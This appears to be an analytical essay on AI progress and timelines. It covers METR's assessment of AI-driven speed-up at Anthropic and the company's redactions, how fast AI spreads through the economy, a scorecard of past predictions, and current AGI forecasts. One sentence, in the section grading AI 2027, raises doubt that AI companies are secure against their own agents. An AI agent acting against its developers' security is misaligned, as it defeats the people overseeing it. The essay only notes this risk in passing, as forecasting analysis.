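According to Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI development tasks by August 2026, up from almost none early in the year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also cites the 26% figure. People still supervised this work, and Claude's share of tasks could differ greatly from its share of progress, since the easiest quarter of the tasks might contribute very little to a better model.

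Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up rose during the autumn. In its August risk report, the company wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer unreleased models. But when METR analysed the company's private numbers for August, it got 1.97, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

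Anthropic's public claim was weaker than its own evidence supported, which is the opposite of hype. The company had a reason to be cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security by the time it reaches that threshold, so admitting it had reached it would raise awkward questions about whether the security was ready.

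Investors may see the threshold differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing document as making "closing the loop" its core business plan. Cotra quotes a version of the filing in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold, based on both the present rate and what it expects from its next models.

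OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The name seems generous, because by OpenAI's own figures its agents still failed in October at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successes on tasks of that length had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI system that can do research largely by itself.

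Such a system is likely to have most difficulty judging which results are worth having. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has built better models since. Still, the result fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

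### Whether the rate will keep rising

METR found no shortage of computing power, data or better methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also thinks the speed-up may be growing. Rodriguez describes what would follow if two years of progress took one year, then six months, then three months. A similar calculation, which Cotra calls the naive extrapolation, gives superintelligence within a year.

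These calculations assume that *g* stays well above *h*. The polls support this a little, because staff reported twice the benefit from a model only a few months newer. In the table, going from 6 to 12 raises the rate of progress from 1.7 to 2.2. But the table omits *h*, and the polls are poor evidence. The rise in published estimates from 1.7 to 1.9 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

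Ramez Naam argued before METR's report that AI progress had not kept accelerating. Public data still mostly support him, but he could not have known about Anthropic's three unreleased models. Even with those models, METR has only one company's scores over a single year. These suggest that progress became faster, but they don't show that it will keep accelerating.

Even without a self-sustaining loop, two years at double speed would move anything the old trend had put at the end of 2030 to the end of 2028. That could decide whether AGI arrives within the three-to-five-year window. The full two years can't be subtracted from the dates based on METR's time horizons, because a four-month doubling time already reflects some of the recent acceleration.

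### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test Anthropic's released models and compare their scores with those of earlier ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did a partial check with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Outsiders can't run the unreleased models, see how much computing power went into each, or examine the evidence on what caused the acceleration.

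METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should on a question this important. Its researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

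Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply equally well if the redacted evidence were weak. METR takes no payment for its assessments and has criticised Anthropic before. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence for the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. This record makes METR's assessment more credible than a company's own, but it is not a substitute for the missing data.

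Since October, six METR employees have had roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. AI companies choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts.

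McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks of METR's report. Another index of test scores would add little. Outsiders would learn more if the company randomly assigned similar research projects to teams using its newest model and teams using a year-old one, gave every team the same computing power, and compared how much each team improved a model.

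OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it published in late November how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. If every company used the same unpublished text and disclosed its training compute, outsiders could see whether methods were improving faster than before, though they would still have to find out whether AI was the reason.

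## Whether capability turns into economic change within five years

Faster AI research could bring AGI before the end of 2031, but hospitals, law firms and government offices would still have to put it to use. Anyone who predicts transformative change within five years therefore also has to argue that adoption will be quick. Critics who expect slow adoption often cite the electric motor, which took about forty years to change American factories.

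### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have remarked that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

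In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) explain why factories were slow to gain from electricity. Steam-age factories used heavy shafts and belts to carry power to their machines. These plants still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Owners who bought electric motors often added them to the old equipment, using each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one department could stop without halting the rest.

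Between 1919 and 1929, the electrified share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) grew by more than 5% a year, up from less than 1% a year over about the previous three decades.

Firms in the 1920s had another reason to reorganise besides electricity. The United States had cut off mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. The speed of the change also makes it harder to argue from this history that AI must spread slowly, because productivity growth picked up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries within a decade. With electrification, fast change followed a long wait, so a forecast for 2031 depends on how long the wait will be for AI.

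### The productivity J-curve

Economists call a related pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology first spends time and money reorganising, so its measured productivity falls before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop their normal work to redesign the firm's processes around AI. The ten then return to their normal work, and all 100 employees produce 20% more than before.

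| Year | Employees on normal work | Output | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $12 million | $120,000 |

The firm breaks even at the end of the third year. A statistician who looked only at the first two years would conclude that AI had made the firm 10% less productive, because the accounts leave out the value of the new processes the ten employees were building.

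*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Firms that introduced AI lost productivity at first and gained in the medium term. Part of the loss was real, since unfinished goods piled up while the firms bought robots and shed workers. Only firms that survived the early losses saw the later gains, so those gains overstate what a firm should expect when it introduces AI.

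People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure, because a technology that never pays off also costs money at the start. Weak productivity growth in 2026 would be about as likely before a boom as it would be if AI never paid off, so by itself it would be little evidence for either outcome.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and argue that AI will change the economy as those did, over decades. Researchers first invent a method, and companies build products with it. People then have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better AI models directly speed up only the beginning of this process.

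The later steps are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

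Ordinary offices face other limits. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, so each firm may have to work out separately how to use AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. If both sides in a legal dispute can draft documents faster, they may send each other more of them.

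Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is meant to hold even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast, so they were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 brought them new readers. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

### Why AI might spread faster

The largest cause of the forty-year delay in electrification was that old plants were too good to scrap, which hardly applies to software. A factory owner in 1905 had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a firm can start renting AI over the internet the same day and cancel a month later.

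Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a product available is different from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI's reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. But by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically when a question needed longer thought. This favours their opponents, because users didn't have to change their habits.

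AGI might remove much larger obstacles. A system that could learn a job as a new employee does would read the files, ask colleagues about unwritten rules, and suggest better ways to organise the work. Firms already know how to take on new staff. Current models mostly can't learn this way. Dwarkesh Patel thinks models have become impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as pessimists predicted, and 80,000 Hours gives this inability to learn on the job as one possible reason. If this is what holds models back, solving it could release several years of delayed progress at once.

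Competition could also shorten the wait. An established insurer can take twenty years to reorganise only if no rival does it in three. A new company that starts with AI agents has no old departments to persuade. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects more generally that gradual early effects don't show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies, since it might diverge later.

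The slow-diffusion argument works only if the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and better systems cannot remove them. This is plausible for a hospital. If a regulator requires a two-year trial before an AI system may prescribe drugs, the trial takes two years however capable the system is. It is much less plausible for an insurer's back office, where most obstacles are old software, missing documentation and staff who don't have time to change how they work.

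The fast-diffusion argument holds only if AI can learn on the job well enough to overcome such obstacles, managers and regulators let it, and enough of the economy resembles the insurer more than the hospital. Nobody has yet built AI that can learn this well. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that point. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, should make them less confident.

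### How many firms use AI

The best American data on business use of AI come from a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any business function", which also covers tasks such as drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

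| Question | Date | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | Reported in May 2024 | 5.4% |
| Producing goods or services | September 2025 | About 9.6% |
| Any business function | End of 2025 | About 18% |
| Any business function | Early May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Any business function | About August 2026 | 22% |

*Companies using AI have nearly doubled* (Schneider, 2024) provides the 2024 figure. The September 2025 figure is calculated from the Federal Reserve (2026), which reports that the rate on the old question rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) dates the end of that year to September. The latest figure comes from two August 2026 publications, the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. Joining the two series would make AI use appear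 to have almost doubled in three months, but most of the jump came from the change in the question's wording.

On the new question, AI use has grown by about four percentage points in eight months. At that pace, just over half of American firms would use AI at the end of 2031. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. It also did not change significantly in the information sector or in finance, although firms there use AI more than most, at 40% and 34%. In retail, the share was about 14%.

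A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees, which raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of individuals in which an even higher share, about 41%, said they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably do so without their employer counting it.

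These surveys show how many people and firms use AI, but not how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, more than had used personal computers at a similar stage. Most used it so rarely that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but the Census survey still counts a firm that writes one advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI agents.

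### Revenue, profits and software

Sales are a better guide to how heavily customers use AI, because customers pay more when they use more. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures call for caution because they are all unaudited, and because a report in December said OpenAI was missing its internal targets. Still, growth on this scale would be hard to explain if customers found the products useless.

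The customers' own profits have changed much less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. These companies could be in the dip of a J-curve, or AI may not be helping them. The answers are also managers' estimates, and few managers know what their profits would have been without AI.

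Randomised trials avoid that problem. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. Many programmers withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor description of AI's effect on programmers in 2026, but METR has no reliable figure to replace it.

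Even a large increase in coding may add little useful software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

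This is probably the clearest evidence that economic change will be slow, because AI is best at programming and software needs no new factories. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it. But download counts exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the extra code.

### Young workers

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They studied payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. The August 2026 update puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19%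 below that of their peers. Its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the researchers are not claiming that AI has reduced employment overall.

Remote work could have produced a similar pattern. The jobs most exposed to AI and the jobs that moved out of the office after 2020 are both largely done at a screen. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The 2025 study reported that the gap remained when it excluded occupations suited to remote work. That counts against this explanation, but the exclusion also removes many of the office jobs where AI should matter most. A better test would compare young workers in the same occupation at firms that have and have not returned to the office.

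Even if AI is the cause of the job shortfall among young people in highly exposed jobs, the effect on the whole economy is still small. If, for example, this group makes up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them is about 0.4% of all jobs, which could be hard to notice amid a normal year's hiring.

### The distance to transformative change

World output grows by about 3% a year. Modellers often define transformative change as a tenfold acceleration, which would mean growth of roughly 30% a year. The estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite implies that AI makes people about 25% more productive while they use it. If people use AI for a share *s* of all working hours, average output per hour rises by 0.25 × *s*.

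| Assumption | World output after five years (now = 1) |
|---|---|
| 3% growth with no further help from AI | 1.16 |
| The same, with AI in 3.5% of working hours | 1.17 |
| The same, with AI in every working hour | 1.45 |
| 30% growth a year | 3.71 |

Putting AI into every working hour within five years would raise productivity more than electrification did in its best decade, when total factor productivity in the American private economy rose by about 22%. Output would still be far below the figure in the last row of the table. To reach that figure by helping people with their work, AI would have to make every working hour 3.2 times as productive.

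Today's tools are therefore a long way from transforming the economy, even if everyone adopts them. But the formula leaves out that AGI would in effect add workers as well as help existing ones, since a company could run as many copies of it as it had chips for.

Small shares can also grow quickly. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion a year, or 0.4% of US GDP. If that total tripled every year, a rate OpenAI's revenue has exceeded since 2025, it would reach about $33 trillion in the autumn of 2031, roughly the size of the American economy today. If it doubled every year, it would reach $4.3 trillion. Neither figure is a forecast, and tripling for five years seems very unlikely without AGI. One would expect low figures in 2026 whether transformation comes in 2031 or never. They are better evidence against transformation by 2028, because so little time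 remains.

### Accepting AGI but not transformation

Slow diffusion is compatible with Hassabis's date for AGI and with Anthropic's promise of powerful AI by January 2029, but it conflicts with company leaders' predictions about how AI will affect the world.

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in 2025 that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. The Industrial Revolution took about a century, so this means about a decade. If AI takes several decades to spread, he is wrong about the speed even if he is right about the date of AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that much of this progress depends on experiments on people, which societies will not let AI companies speed up at will. If powerful AI arrived in 2028,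 Amodei's 5 to 10 years would end between 2033 and 2038, so a lack of change by 2031 would not prove him wrong.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The five years end in May 2030. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, this won't happen by then, although he said only that it "could" happen.

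OpenAI's charter is a harder case, because it defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. A system might therefore do everything office workers were paid for in 2026 and still not meet the charter's definition in 2031, because by then most valuable work would be something else. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the list of tasks in advance.

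## How predictions made since 2021 have turned out, and what independent forecasters expect

Nobody can judge Amodei's warning about office jobs until 2030, but the deadlines for many other predictions made since 2021 have passed. In the table below, the first four predictions came from people who expected fast progress and the other five from people who doubted it. Predictions hedged with "probably" or "may" are marked as if they were unhedged, which is harsh on the people who made them.

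| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Models still failed at much ordinary work | False |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Programming agents sold well, but others found few users | Partly true |
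| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | No sign of this outside a few companies | False |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Figures for test scores, revenue, computing power and more | During 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | Partly true |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | None | Models improved greatly but still make things up | Too vague |
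| Marcus, March 2024 | "No massive advance" | End of 2024 | No GPT-5, but the first reasoning models | Partly true |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | No AGI on most definitions | True |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents "far from reliable", except perhaps in narrow uses | End of 2025 | Much as he said | True |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | End of 2025 | Two companies' systems reached gold standard | False, if read as "no" |

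Musk's prediction failed most clearly, since the best models could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said at Davos that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year, and would exist by 2027 at the latest.

Altman was right about one occupation, programming. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), companies struggled to find users for general-purpose agents, such as the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. By September, however, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

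Amodei's defence is that he did not say whose code he meant. Even for Anthropic's own code, the public figures don't clearly support his prediction. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company put Claude's share of its merged code at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after his deadline. He had also said that AI might be writing "essentially all" code within a year, by March 2026.

Marcus's 2022 essay gave no date or test for its claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. GPT-4 refuted the claim a year later if it meant that bigger models would stop getting better, but it is still open if it meant that deep learning alone will never be reliable. His later predictions are much easier to check. One is a pending bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. His November 2026 essay, *The great Generative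 AI unraveling*, is too recent to score.

Marcus and the *AI 2027* team had similar expectations for AI agents. *AI 2027* described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and the team later judged this description "broadly accurate".

### How *AI 2027* has held up

In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with how fast the team had said it would. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted.

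The overall figure depended heavily on how the authors averaged these results. Progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category and 75% when averaged over the 15 individual predictions, which had a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, so the authors preferred the category averages.

A critic quoted at Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous, because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's help to researchers, on which their whole scenario depends, had reached only 17% of the level they predicted. One author replied that revenue was a better sign of usefulness and had since overtaken the forecast.

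In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the second left out older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. The group also listed some clear misses. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which has not happened as far as the group knows. The leading American company in the story is by then secure against criminal groups and its own disgruntled staff, but the group doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic is secure even against its own agents. The largest error was about public opinion, since the survey the group had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI.

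The story's figures for 2026 have also had mixed results. In it, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have passed the revenue figure, if press reports are right, but Anthropic had not reached the $2.5 trillion value at the end of its first day of trading.

The scenario looks much less accurate on time horizons. A central version of its forecast has AI completing programming tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three working weeks, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. In March, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was about 4 hours. If that doubled every four months, it would reach about 19 hours in December, which would be about eleven months behind the forecast.

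In November, the AI Futures Project concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure had done worst in February and was now the furthest ahead. Some of the change is probably due to how it was measured, because the February figure was the authors' own guess and the November one comes from a single company that redacted most of the evidence.

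Naam, who thinks the scenario badly overestimates what AI can do in real research, still writes that such forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate".

### How the choice of cases changes the score

If a partly true prediction counts as half and a vague one counts as nothing, the people in the table who expected fast progress score 1 out of 4, and the doubters score 2.5 out of 5. Replacing one case and dropping another would erase the doubters' lead.

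AGI did not arrive in 2025, which made Musk's prediction wrong and Marcus's right, so the table counts one outcome twice. "No AGI this year" is also a very safe prediction. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, someone who predicted every January that it wouldn't arrive that year would be right 19 times out of 20 on average, without knowing anything about AI.

Both camps would score 1.5 out of 4 if the table left out that prediction and replaced Musk with Daniel Kokotajlo, marked partly true. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed three errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022,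 three years earlier than he predicted. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander is a friendly judge because he helped to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but two of the three errors were about events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo predicted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks that forecast as still open. It marks his claim that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead as wrong, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind and much cheaper.

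A fairer test uses a list of predictions fixed before the outcomes were known. The annual State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Nobody can drop the failures afterwards, but the writers choose what to predict, so whether that success rate shows good judgement depends on how hard the questions were.

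A survey by the website AI Digest avoids this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
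| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

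Most of these people were early in their careers and worried about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were probably more bullish than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an old figure to start from. OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

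In the survey, forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was too small to mean anything. A year of results like these gives little reason to trust either group's date for AGI.

### Scoring probabilities

True and false are poor marks for a forecast such as "2.3%". The usual alternative is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better. If two people give an event chances of 10% and 60% and it happens, they score

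(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. If the real chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her score will on average be

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A single event can still mislead. If the real chance in the example was 10%, the person who said 60% was merely lucky. Over many such events she would average 0.34 and her rival 0.09.

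The mathematics olympiad is the best-known case in which doubters did badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament on risks to humanity. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The two groups' forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

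People who worried about AI did not do much better. Paul Christiano put the chance at about 8%, which scores 0.85. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, put it at 16% or more, which scores 0.71 at worst.

The bullish forecasters in the AI Digest survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median answers were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score was also mediocre, at 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, though three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

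AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has expected both too much progress and too little. He had seen good arguments that progress in 2025 might be very fast, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). GPT-5 reached about 3 hours. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic implies about 1.7.

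### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts come from four main sources, each drawing on a very different group of people. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the views of a standing panel. Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, and about 1,800 to 1,900 people have answered each of its two main AGI questions. The AI Futures Project is a handful of specialists who build mathematical models of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a separate forecast for each specialist.

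| Forecasters | Target | Collected | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | October 2023 | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 2116 | Feasible, even if nobody adopts them |
| Research Institute's experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
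| The institute's superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI, including a robotics test | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Halstead | Automated coder | August 2026 | January 2029 | The same |
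| Lifland | Automated coder | August 2026 | January 2030 | The same |
| All the AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| All the AI Futures authors | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |

An automated coder is an AI system so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher is a system so good at research as a whole that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.

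The panel's 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts' median chance of that is 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, they are giving AGI about a 40% chance by then, and their date for an even chance is later still. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, although their medians were only two years apart and they work on the same model in the same small organisation.

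The August forecast rests partly on a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 if their speed without AI is 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would require programmers to be 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which would take about 21 months and put the automated coder in May 2028.

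METR's latest trial found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. Starting at 1.2 puts the automated coder in the spring of 2029, and starting at 1.04 puts it in the spring of 2030, so uncertainty about the starting point shifts the forecast by only about a year. The assumption that the gain keeps doubling is weaker. Kokotajlo based the doubling time largely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported going from 1.25 to 4 times as fast in seven months, and such reports are unreliable.

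### The November update

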